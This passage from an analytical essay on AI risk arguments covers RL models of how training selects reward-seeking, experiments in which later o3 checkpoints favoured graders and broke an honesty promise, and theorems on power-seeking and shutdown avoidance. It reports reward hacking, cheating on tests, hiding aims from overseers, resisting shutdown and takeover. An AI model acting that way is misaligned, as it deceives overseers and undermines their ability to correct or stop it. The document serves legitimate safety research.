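All three quantities lie between 0 and 1, so the toy model works with their log-odds, where the log-odds of *p* is log(p / (1 − p)). Training pushes each one in the direction that raises J. In a single environment, this gives:

d(log-odds of p)/dt = a × p(1 − p)(s − l)

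d(log-odds of s)/dt = b × ps(1 − s)

d(log-odds of l)/dt = c × (1 − p)l(1 − l)

The constants *a*, *b* and *c* describe how quickly the AI learns each thing. According to the first equation, reward-seeking spreads whenever it scores better than the local habits, but very slowly while it is rare, because training then has few examples of it to reward. According to the other two, the AI gets better at whichever it practices, reward-seeking or the local habits.

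Reward-seeking can win in a single environment if it scores better at first and the local habits improve slowly. It can also win from an equal start if it improves much faster. But if the local habits catch up while reward-seeking is still rare, it never becomes common.

Training on varied environments changes this because what an AI learns in one can carry over to others. An AI that learns to predict what the grader will check in one coding task may do the same in the next, while a trick specific to one program may be useless elsewhere. In the equations, each environment therefore contributes to learning in every other, by an amount that depends on how similar the two are.

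#### A worked case

Suppose there are *n* equally difficult environments, reward-seeking carries over fully between them, and local habits don't carry over at all. Local habits score 0.5 at first. Reward-seeking scores 0.8 throughout, to keep the calculation simple. The AI seeks reward in one attempt in 1,000, and *a* and *c* are both 1.

While *p* is small, the first equation means that 1/*p* falls from its starting value of 1,000 at a rate of about *n*(*s* − *l*). The local habits take about 6.5 units of time to reach 0.8, and the gap between *s* and *l* adds up to 0.83 over that period. So 1/*p* can fall by only about 0.83*n* before reward-seeking loses its advantage.

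With 1,000 environments, 1/p falls to about 170. When the local habits catch up, the AI is seeking reward in only 0.6% of attempts, and reward-seeking then fades. With 1,500 environments, reward-seeking takes over while the local habits still score only about 0.7. The AI then hardly uses the local habits, so they stop improving.

| How often the AI seeks reward at first | Environments needed for reward-seeking to take over |
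|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 130 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 12,000 |

The main prediction of *Physics of RL* is that if reward-seeking is ten times rarer at the start of training, it needs roughly ten times as much task variety to be selected. The boundary between where it is selected and where it isn't is therefore close to a straight line when both scales are logarithmic. A developer who keeps adding new kinds of tasks could not rely on initial rarity alone to prevent reward-seeking.

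The exact numbers mean little. If reward-seeking improved with practice, it would need fewer environments. If only a tenth of each lesson carried over, it would need about 12,000 environments instead of 1,200. *Physics of RL* also reports simulations with up to 10,000 environments that varied in difficulty and in how similar they were. The boundary had much the same shape, but because of how the simulations were scaled, only its slope is meaningful.

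#### Doubts about the model

The most important assumption is that reward-seeking scores better at first. If the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, and the instructions make clear what that is, thinking about the grader may bring no advantage. The advantage comes from imperfect grading, so improving the grader would weaken the pressure towards reward-seeking.

One reader of *Physics of RL* wanted the model to account for the time an AI spends reasoning about the grader. The post assumes that developers don't penalise long reasoning, but if reward-seeking only works because the AI has already learned the local skill, the extra reasoning may not be worth the time. The same reader pointed out that arithmetic also carries over between tasks, and nobody would call it reward-seeking. This is a serious gap in the model, because its equations apply equally to any habit that is useful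 across many tasks. A general habit of working out what the user meant could win for the same reason, as long as it scored well enough.

The equations therefore imply that training favours general habits over local ones, but not that it favours bad motives over good ones. To predict a bad motive, someone would also have to show that it scores better than the good one or that the AI starts out more inclined towards it.

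### Why the starting point matters

A toy model from the research group Geodesic deals with that starting inclination. An AI can respond to a task in several ways, and training changes the log of each response's weight at a rate of:

(chance of that response) × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose that in 20% of attempts an AI succeeds because it wants to help, in 10% it succeeds because it wants a high score, and in 70% it fails. Success earns 1 and failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.3 and each success earns 0.7 more than average. The wish to help gains 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and reward-seeking gains 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Training rewards both motives equally each time they appear, but the wish to help appears more often, so its lead grows.

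By the time this AI reaches a 99% success rate, the ratio has grown from 2:1 to about 14:1. Bayesian updating would have left it at 2:1. Geodesic proves that in this model the ratio between two equally good responses always grows if one starts ahead. If reward-seeking had started ahead instead, its lead would have grown in the same way, and the developers would have seen the same scores throughout.

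When cheating scores better than honest work, an AI that first learns to work honestly can still learn to cheat later. Geodesic models an AI that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly but can always get full marks by cheating. If it starts out equally likely to do either, it learns to cheat. If cheating is rare enough at the start, the AI first learns to work honestly. But once nearly all of its attempts are honest, the average reward is about 0.8 and only cheating scores above it, so with enough further training the AI switches to cheating.

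Luck also matters, because real training uses a limited sample of attempts at each step. In Geodesic's simulations, identical AIs sometimes ended up with different habits because of what they happened to try first. A developer could therefore run the same training twice and get a well-behaved model from one run and a cheating model from the other.

Geodesic says that none of this proves language models behave the same way, and the results partly depend on the formula it uses for choosing responses. It does cite an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues (2026), who built language models with a deliberate mixture of habits and found that reinforcement learning could change them in much the way the toy model describes. Those models were artificial, so ordinary ones may behave differently. In related work on reasoning tasks, *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can match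 problems to different strategies already in the model's earlier training data, and that choosing between strategies sometimes mattered more than improving them. That fits the idea that later training mostly amplifies what is already there, although a strategy for solving a problem is much easier to observe than a motive.

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* is hopeful about this. If training leaves a model's motives less settled than its actions, developers may be able to give the model good motives that survive even when some tasks reward bad behaviour. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, is more cautious and thinks people should be humble about how well anyone can predict the effects of such attempts. Geodesic's cheating example supports that caution, because good motives last only if they do not reduce the model's reward too much.

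### Measuring the pressures in training

On 3 December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced a more general framework, the *trait selection decomposition*. Teun van der Weij wrote the paper with colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The decomposition splits the change in how common a trait is during training into the amount caused by each pressure. A trait could be anything from writing long answers to thinking about the grader.

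This is useful because two developers could see the same rise in reward-seeking for different reasons. Reward-seeking might earn higher scores on most of the first developer's tasks, but on only a few of the second's, and spread from those to the rest. The first developer would need better graders on almost all tasks, while the second could fix or remove a few tasks.

The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* suggests why. If a developer splits the same amount of training among twice as many environments, each habit specific to one environment gets half as much practice, while a habit that carries over fully gets as much as before.

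Van der Weij and colleagues checked the framework on several kinds of reinforcement learning and several models, whereas *Physics of RL* reports only simulations. But a framework can correctly explain the pressures in one training run without letting a developer predict how strong they will be in the next, larger run.

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Even a perfect theory of selection would need a way to detect reward-seeking, and a reward-seeker usually behaves just like a helpful model. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, addressed this by changing what a model believed about its grader and observing whether its behaviour changed too.

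Højmark and colleagues could not simply tell the model what the grader wanted, because capable models often recognise this as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a stated conflict between users and grader as a test and sided with the users. The researchers instead trained models on invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the new belief was true, using about 4,600 documents for each belief. The documents described what someone preferred but never showed an AI acting on it, so the model could not just copy the behaviour.

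The researchers' first attempts did not work. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law required a certain style of code. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. A model that wants to help users might similarly start doing what graders reward because it assumes users want that too.

The final design therefore set the grader against someone else. One copy of a model learned that graders prefer compact lists and users prefer explicit loops, and another copy learned the opposite. If R is how often a copy writes compact lists, the difference is:

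R(grader wants lists, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want lists)

A positive difference means the model sides with the grader. Neither style is better, so a model has little reason to choose one except to please somebody. Højmark and colleagues repeated the test with two other coding habits. They also ran versions in which the grader's preference conflicted with that of OpenAI's leadership or with an invented European law.

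They first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They had trained one version to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. This check matters because a method that found reward-seeking everywhere would be useless.

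#### What happened to o3

Højmark and colleagues then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a single training run, which was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly on average, though the trend was clearer on some tests than on others.

The results changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader, such as conflicts between users and OpenAI's leadership. This makes the finding much more convincing, because if later versions had just been better at absorbing documents, they should have responded more strongly to everyone's preferences.

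In another test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. Some versions had learned that graders reward finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
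|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about graders roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and raised them about 68-fold in the late one, from 0.09/0.91 to 0.87/0.13. When the late version thought honesty would score well, it was more honest than the early one, so someone who tested it only in that case would have concluded that training had improved its character.

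Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to exploit faulty tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Learning to cheat on particular tests therefore seems to have strengthened its motive to satisfy graders in general.

#### What the experiment can test

These results support the claim that reinforcement learning can make reward-seeking more common. They would have counted against it if the later versions of o3 had sided with the grader no more than the earlier ones, or if their response to every other authority had grown just as much.

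The o3 results don't test the prediction about variety, because the versions of o3 differed in how much training they had received, and nobody changed the number of environments separately. Finding no change in reward-seeking across the versions would not have refuted *Physics of RL* either, because its defenders could have said that o3's training was not varied enough to cross the boundary. A better test would train copies of one model with the same amount of computing power but different numbers of environments. If the copies with more varied training were no more inclined to seek reward, even though reward-seeking scored better and carried over well, the prediction would be wrong.

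*Physics of RL* suggests experiments in which researchers would choose tasks where thinking about the grader helps, make that habit common enough to study, and train a model on one environment at a time. They could then measure how well the habit and the skills specific to each environment carry over, and use the results to predict what happens when they train on many environments together.

Some evidence already bears on whether thinking about the grader helps. Højmark and colleagues cite a report in which Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5. Suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. We would expect this result if reward-seeking gave a real advantage, but suppressing something inside a network can also damage abilities unrelated to motives.

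The o3 experiment is also limited to one training run of an outdated model, and mostly to coding tasks, where graders are unusually visible. OpenAI gave o3 safety training before releasing it, so the figures do not describe the version people used. Højmark and colleagues also admit they can't rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents made the grader more persuasive. Teaching models about honesty probably had side effects too, because in the early version both sets of documents made broken promises much rarer.

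#### From reward-seeking to something worse

A reward-seeker is not necessarily dangerous, because it does what the developers want while a good grader is watching. It becomes a problem when the grader is flawed or absent, or no longer has any influence over the model. More training may not help, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants already gets full marks, so there is nothing to correct. Training it on its failures could instead teach it more about when graders are watching.

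The experiment also can't show whether a model seeks reward for its own sake or to protect some other aim, a difference that matters a great deal to the argument for catastrophe. A model that seeks only a high score on its current task may have little use for a plan that takes years. But one that seeks reward so that developers won't change its aims is already scheming, and it would stop behaving well once developers could no longer change those aims.

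*Physics of RL* treats reasoning about reward as a necessary step towards that kind of scheming. One reader disagreed, and imagined an AI that is supposed to promote dumbbells but has learned to promote dumbbells with arms attached. The AI might hide this aim because hiding it leads to more dumbbells with arms, without ever thinking about reward. Another reader replied that an AI can't deliberately protect its aims from training unless it thinks about how training works. That seems right, but an AI could also hide its aims from the people who decide whether to release it. Measuring reward-seeking would then miss some of the models most worth worrying about.

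## What the power-seeking theorems prove

An AI with an unintended aim could do little lasting harm if it never tried to gain power. The fourth step in the argument is that it probably would try, because of instrumental convergence. In his 2012 statement of that idea, Bostrom argued that some means, such as survival and resources, would help with "a wide range of final goals", and inferred from this that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

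Thorstad separates this into two claims and adds the stronger one that the argument for catastrophe needs:

1. Some things would help agents achieve many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents will probably pursue those things.
3. Many will pursue them so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control.

Someone can accept the first claim and reject the others. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire would help him get what he wants, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take too much of his time and he might fail. Even among people who devote their lives to getting rich, most have no wish to rule the world.

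### Power as the ability to reach many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved the best-known theorems on this subject. They use a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent in reinforcement learning. The world has a finite number of *states*. In each one the agent takes an action, which moves it to another state or keeps it where it is. Each state *s* gives a reward R(s), and the agent multiplies rewards by γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step it has to wait. A path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on is therefore worth:

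R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

An *optimal* agent always takes the path with the highest total. Call that total V(s), where *s* is the state it starts from. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

The definition subtracts R(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that. The fraction at the front turns a total over many steps into an average per step. The definition doesn't refer to other people, so a hermit who could do whatever he liked in his own valley would have a lot of power in this sense.

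### Two rooms and a shutdown state

In the paper's main example, an agent can enter a room on the right, enter a room on the left or shut down for good. Once it has entered a room, it can't get out. The right room has two places, and the agent can stay in either for as long as it likes. The left room also has two, but the agent can stay in only one of them and has to leave the other after each visit.

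Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent is so patient that it cares only about its long-run average reward. If it shuts down, it gets the reward of a single state forever, which averages 1/2. In the room on the right, it can pick the better of two random rewards, which averages 2/3. In the room on the left, it has to keep leaving one of the two places. If that place is the better one, the agent can be there only half the time, which lowers the overall average to 7/12.

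Turner and colleagues calculated these averages. The same assumptions also give how often each choice is best:

| Choice | Power afterwards | How often it is the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Go right | 0.67 | 47% |
| Go left | 0.58 | 29% |
| Shut down | 0.50 | 24% |

Shutting down is optimal for fewer random goals than any other choice, but it is still optimal for nearly a quarter of them because this small world has few other states.

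The result depends heavily on the agent's patience. If the agent cared only about its next step, each choice would be best a third of the time. Patience gives an agent in this model more reason to avoid shutdown, and the same system could also show the effect found in Thompson's economic model, where patience made a ruthless AI more willing to let people keep working.

#### The two theorems

The percentages depend on rewards being independent and evenly spread. To avoid that assumption, Turner and colleagues count *permutations*, which are the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. Suppose shutdown is worth 3, each place on the left 2 and each place on the right 1. The agent shuts down, but if we swap the 3 with one of the 1s, it goes right instead.

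Let F(s) be the set of all the ways an agent starting from *s* could divide its future time among states. F(s) *contains a copy* of F(s′) if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns everything in F(s′) into something in F(s). The room on the right contains a copy of the room on the left because the agent can do everything there that it could do on the left, and more.

The first theorem is that if F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then for any γ:

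POWER(s) ≥_most POWER(s′)

The symbol ≥_most means that, for any belief about the agent's rewards, even certainty about what they are, at least as many permutations of that belief give more power to state *s* as give more power to state *s′*.

The second theorem concerns what the agent does. Let P(a) be the probability that action *a* is optimal. If *a* leads to a region that contains a copy of the region *a′* leads to, and the agent has no other way into either region, then:

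P(a) ≥_most P(a′)

The proofs pair each assignment of rewards that makes going left better with one that makes going right better. They do this by swapping the rewards on the left with their counterparts on the right. Different starting assignments always lead to different swapped ones, so at least as many assignments make going right better as make going left better.

To address shutdown, Turner and colleagues use a related result about agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Such an agent tends to avoid ending up in any one state it can never leave, if it could stay in other states instead. Suppose that in Pac-Man, going left means meeting a ghost that ends the game, while going right leaves thousands of possible futures. Most reward functions therefore favour going right, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

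#### When power is a detour

Turner and colleagues show that optimal agents do not always go where they have the most power. Suppose an agent can go straight to a room with two places to stay, or go first to a third place, where it can stay or continue to the room. The agent has more power at the third place, 3/4 compared with 2/3 in the room, because it can still reach all three places. But two times out of three the best place is in the room, so the agent goes straight there. Similarly, a person may take a job they like instead of pursuing another degree that would keep more careers open.

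Turner and colleagues write that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. They acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal, that most real tasks involve information the agent can't see, and that designers try to choose good rewards instead of picking them at random.

### One time in six

These theorems rest on a simple counting argument. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses the example of a Pac-Man game that can end in death, a cherry or an apple. If the endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible orders, and death is best in two of them. Similarly, if an agent can choose among six endings, one of which is shutdown, and its utilities are random with no bias towards any ending, it will choose shutdown one time in six. With 1,000 endings, it would choose shutdown one time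 in 1,000.

Turner and Tadepalli also prove that the result holds for agents that aren't optimal, as long as changing their settings can redirect them. If every setting that leads to shutdown can be rearranged in five different ways that lead elsewhere, and no two settings share a rearrangement, then at least five times as many settings lead elsewhere as lead to shutdown. A program that always takes the same action is an exception, because no setting changes what it does. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that AI will become easier to redirect as it becomes more useful, since people want one system that can do many jobs.

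But one in six is the right probability only if training is equally likely to make each ending the agent's favourite. The argument that most possible motives are bad has the same gap.

### An earlier theorem and a later one

Benson-Tilsen and Soares avoid that gap by not counting goals. Their theorem concerns an agent that is indifferent to the region where people live, and they extend it to an agent that cares about the region a little. Suppose the agent could take resources from that region, replace what it spent to get them, and use the rest to gain 8 extra units of utility elsewhere, while disturbing the region could lose it at most 5 units. Every optimal plan then involves taking resources from the region.

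"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" illustrates its theorem with a toy universe made of rows of 0s and 1s. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the rows it cares about, and it can burn a digit in any row to get the energy to change a digit elsewhere. If there are enough 0s to change, it burns all the digits, or all but one, in a row it doesn't care about. If it does care about a row, it changes or burns the 0s there until at most one is left. Either way, it doesn't leave the row as it was. The theorem is convincing about an agent like this, but it can't show whether training would produce an AI that cares so little about people.

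Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for training by considering all the goals that fit what the agent did in training. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's behavior. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end.

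Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on but can't return to any state it saw in training. Training has not determined how much it values the new states. If the agent is patient enough, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state it could keep revisiting turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that favours avoiding it. The new goal fits the training just as well. With *n* such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training therefore favour avoiding shutdown, which is 5/6 when *n* is five.

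This is an improvement, because it excludes goals that training would have ruled out. But Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent picks at random among the remaining goals, and a real system does not value unfamiliar situations at random. For example, a model that has learned to stop when its user asks will often stop in a new program too. Their model also makes shutdown unattractive from the start, because the agent collects the reward for shutting down only once but can collect other rewards repeatedly, and no reward is negative. If continuing to work could bring negative rewards, the agent might prefer to shut down.

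### Thorstad's three objections

Thorstad thinks the theorems don't support the claim that many agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. He focuses on Turner and colleagues' version, since most of the others build on it.

His first complaint is that the theorem supports a different premise. A tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain why people couldn't simply switch off an AI that was already trying to disempower humanity, but not why it was trying. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that patient agents would gather resources at others' expense. Their definition of power also fits an agent that puts itself in the best position to save whales.

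This is right as a matter of logic. If the shutdown result held for real systems, it would mostly support the fifth link in the chain, that people fail to stop dangerous AI. That would still matter, because developers rely on being able to switch off a system whose faults they discover late. But it would take a separate argument to show that the system was doing something catastrophic.

#### Dreamland

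Thorstad next replaces the single shutdown state in the two-room example with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. Nothing happens there except harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of each room, so the theorem now implies that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland.

The effect could be large. If we replace shutdown, one of the six endings, with 95 harmless dreams and leave the other five endings alone, an agent with random utilities chooses a dream 95% of the time, though nothing in the outside world has changed.

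Someone who trusts the theorem as a prediction could accept this, but they would also have to accept that developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. The more natural reply is that a sensible agent would see the dreams as much the same and not be tempted by their number. Thorstad sympathizes with that reply but points out that if 95 similar dreams shouldn't count as 95 reasons to enter Dreamland, the number of states outside shutdown is not by itself a reason to avoid shutdown.

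The theorem was attractive because it seemed to need no assumptions about what agents care about. A defender could say that states in the real world differ in ways that matter, while dreams don't, but that would add such an assumption, even if it is probably true for most goals anyone would build into an AI.

#### The old lady at the crossing

Thorstad's last objection is that counting permutations of an agent's utilities doesn't show how likely that agent is to behave badly. He imagines meeting an old lady who wants to cross the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a man who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that man. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more permutations that favour a crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

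Similarly, most permutations of a shutdown-seeking agent's rewards may favour avoiding shutdown, but we can infer little from this about what slightly different training would have produced. That depends on how the agent learns its values, which Turner and colleagues don't model.

This seems the strongest objection to me, since it applies to any argument that relies on counting goals and leaves out where they come from. But the example of the old lady doesn't show that AI will turn out well either. Thorstad's upbringing gave him decent values through a process that people understand fairly well and have seen work many times. Nobody has such a long record with AI, and the experiments on o3 suggest that training can strengthen motives its designers did not intend.

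### Knowing nothing about an agent's desires

Gallow grants much more to the argument than Thorstad does. He supposes that we know nothing about what a superintelligent AI wants, treats its desires as a random draw from all possible desires, and asks what we could predict about its choices. In his model, no outcome is more likely than another to satisfy the AI, and learning how much it wants one outcome doesn't help us predict how much it wants any other.

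On these assumptions, an AI facing a single decision between two acts is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is gathering resources and the other is sitting still. Some desires make gathering resources pointless. For example, an AI that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would just delay the milk by stopping to improve its technology.

Gallow finds that the AI is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that keep its desires as they are, and acts that give it more choices later. Chance matters because an option has to be extremely good to beat several others, and a gamble over 100 outcomes rarely is. The AI's desires for those outcomes mostly average out, whereas a sure outcome is more often wonderful or terrible. In one illustration with three acts, the AI's chances of choosing each are 38%, 33% and 29%, which is a small bias.

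None of the three biases is a drive for survival or resources. An AI that made itself more intelligent might be less sure what it would do next, which would leave more to chance. Killing everyone would remove the choices that come from dealing with other people. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the bias towards keeping one's desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

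The bias towards having more choices could still be important, though. Suppose an AI has ten possible plans, each equally likely to be the best, and nine of them begin with earning money. Neither plan in any pair is more likely to be better, but the AI will start by earning money nine times out of ten. A result about pairs of acts can therefore make instrumental convergence look weaker than it is.

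How much weaker depends on whether the nine plans are separate chances. If all nine end in nearly the same way, an AI that dislikes one will probably dislike the rest, and the nine may be little better than one plan. Gallow rules this out by assuming that desires are independent, but real agents usually value similar outcomes similarly. The assumption makes Dreamland attractive for the same reason.

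Gallow concludes that the biases give at most weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default result of superintelligence, and that better answers will require more empirical work. *The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid random goals by treating the chance that people will override an AI as a disadvantage to the AI, whatever its goals. The paper says this shows only an incentive and doesn't predict what an AI will do.

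### Tarsney's decision trees

The philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks these critics have overlooked something true. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, he describes an agent's situation with a *decision tree*, without rewards or discounting. The agent chooses the path at some branches, and chance determines it at others. Each path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, so a situation matters only for the *lotteries* the agent can bring about from it, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability.

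Like Gallow, Tarsney considers an agent with random goals, but he assumes less about them. He assumes that swapping the utilities of two outcomes doesn't change how likely a set of goals is, that no range of possible goals has zero probability, and that the agent almost certainly values some outcomes more than others.

He then distinguishes three grades of instrumental convergence. A goal is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the option that serves it as to choose the alternative. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose that option, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

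#### More options

Tarsney's simplest definition of power is *inclusion*. One situation gives at least as much power as another if it makes available every lottery the other does, and strictly more if it also makes available at least one lottery the other doesn't. Proposition 1 is that having at least as much power is weakly convergent, and that having strictly more is strictly but not absolutely convergent.

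Suppose an agent can choose between a café that serves tea and coffee and one that serves tea, coffee and juice. If it never ranks two drinks equally, juice is its favourite a third of the time, and it goes to the second café. Otherwise both cafés are equally good and it picks one at random, so it chooses the longer menu two thirds of the time overall. The general proof works the same way. Adding lotteries to a set can never make the best one worse. Any lottery outside the smaller set is also better than everything in that set for some range of possible goals.

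Power as *interiority* is more demanding because it requires the larger set of lotteries to surround the smaller one, so that the agent can shift the probabilities a little further in every direction. Suppose there are three outcomes. In one situation, the agent can give any outcome it chooses a 50% chance, with 25% for each of the others. In another, it can give its chosen outcome 80%, with 10% for each of the others. Every agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes does better in the second situation.

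Power as interiority is absolutely convergent (Proposition 2). The proof takes the best lottery in the smaller set and moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The larger set always contains the resulting lottery, which the agent prefers to everything in the smaller set.

An agent will even take risks for this kind of power. Suppose it values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0. The less powerful situation is worth 0.5 to it and the more powerful one 0.8. It would accept up to a 37.5% chance of getting nothing to reach the more powerful one, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5.

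Tarsney argues that these results cover several of the means Bostrom listed. An agent that survives could usually do nothing and get the same lottery as if it had been destroyed, so survival gives it at least as many options. Money and energy come close to interiority when they help with any aim. But real choices nearly always rule out some options. Someone who takes a powerful job loses the chance of a quiet life, so neither set of options contains the other.

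#### Comparing different options

To cover more cases, Tarsney tries a definition that ignores which particular outcomes the agent can influence. One situation gives more power than another if the outcomes can be relabeled so that the first contains all the second's lotteries. This is close to Turner and colleagues' idea of containing a copy. Proposition 3 is that power in this sense is weakly but not strictly convergent.

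The weak part follows from symmetry, since a random agent has no bias towards one set of labels. For the other part, Tarsney gives an example with two choices:

| Choice | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

An agent that goes down can choose between two lotteries, and one of them is the lottery it would get by going up, with A and B swapped. Going down therefore gives it more power. But an agent that prefers A goes up, and one that prefers B goes down, so a random agent is equally likely to do either. The other lottery is useful only to agents that would have gone down anyway.

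#### Options that power can't rank

Tarsney also proves that no ranking of *all* situations by power could predict what random agents choose. Suppose there are six outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other five with a 20% chance each. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 37.5%, which leaves the other five with 12.5% each.

An agent that is happy with five of six outcomes and dreads the sixth gets an expected utility of 1 if it can rule one outcome out, and 0.875 if it can instead make one likelier. An agent that wants only one of the six gets 0.2 and 0.375 respectively. Most random agents will therefore choose to rule an outcome out if most of them are easy to please, and to make one likelier if most are hard to please. We can't tell which option gives more useful power without knowing something about the agents' goals.

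The power-seeking theorems can't compare options that give different kinds of power, which limits the argument for instrumental convergence even for people who accept the rest of it. For example, an AI company might want to know whether its system would take more computing power if doing so attracted attention. The theorems can't answer that, because one option gives the system more computing power and the other gives it more freedom from scrutiny.

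#### Near-absolute power

An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it could gain almost complete control. *Absolute power* means being able to bring about any outcome with certainty. It makes every lottery over outcomes available, so no agent of this kind could do better without it, and most could do worse. No real agent could have absolute power, but Tarsney shows that coming close is nearly as attractive.

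In the example with six outcomes, suppose an agent could give any outcome a 99% chance, with the remaining 1% spread evenly over the other five. The agent that wants only one outcome would now get 0.99 instead of 0.375, so it would accept a large risk for that much control. The agent that wants to avoid only one outcome would get 0.998, slightly less than it gets by ruling that outcome out. An agent that is already nearly satisfied therefore has little reason to seek more power, even when it could gain almost complete control.

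Instrumental convergence is therefore most informative about the case people worried about AI have in mind, a system so capable that it has a good chance of taking over. It is much less informative about a world with many competing AI systems, companies and governments, where nobody can get close to complete control and trying to is dangerous. An AI that turns down small amounts of power in tests could also behave differently if it had a realistic chance of near-absolute power, because the gain would be much larger.

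### Where Tarsney and Thorstad agree

Tarsney wrote partly in answer to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney and Thorstad disagree about how much of instrumental convergence is true, but they agree that the theorems from reinforcement learning were not a satisfactory general proof of it. Tarsney thinks he has proved a more general version that contains some truth, but he doesn't claim to have shown that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe.

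Both also accept that one agent's power is not necessarily bad for others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. Each has complete power over the pizza, and nobody has taken it from the others. People fight over power when they want different things and won't give way. Tarsney leaves open when an agent that wants power for itself would also want to take it from people, which is the step from Thorstad's second claim to his third.

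Most importantly, neither thinks that random goals are a good description of the AI systems companies will build. Tarsney says he has given no argument that they are, and that future systems might have values that make them uninterested in power or safe to trust with it. He adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent AI would be more than enough reason to worry. He is right, but none of the theorems shows that the chance is that high for a trained system. Evidence about that chance has to come from studying what training does.

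## How formal results lead to alignment proposals

A proof that a kind of AI system is dangerous has to state the conditions that make it dangerous, and designers may be able to change one of them. If optimising a measure fails because its errors have a heavy tail, developers could cap the scores. If varied training favours reward-seeking because flawed graders reward it, developers could improve the graders. If agents avoid shutdown in situations unlike those in training, developers could add shutdown requests to the training.

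The papers that propose remedies mostly follow this reasoning without stating it as a general principle. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) comes close to stating it. It sets out the decision facing a robot with an off switch, then varies the assumptions to see which lead the robot to disable the switch.

However, changing an assumption blocks one proof of danger without proving safety. A remedy needs its own proof or experiment, and it can fail if the original model was too simple. Thorstad pointed out that, on a literal reading of the power-seeking theorems, developers could make AI safe by telling it about a large network of harmless dreams, but nobody would rely on that remedy.

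### An agent that is unsure what people want

A standard agent treats its reward function as certain, so it has nothing to learn from a person who tries to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model a robot designed to maximize the human's utility but uncertain what that utility is. The robot has a plan and can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while the human decides whether to switch the robot off.

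Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the plan is worth 10 to the human and a 20% chance that it is worth −30. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a human who knows what she wants will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, which is 6 more than acting at once.

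If *U* is the plan's value to a human who always decides correctly, the advantage of waiting is the smaller of these two quantities:

E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0) and E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)

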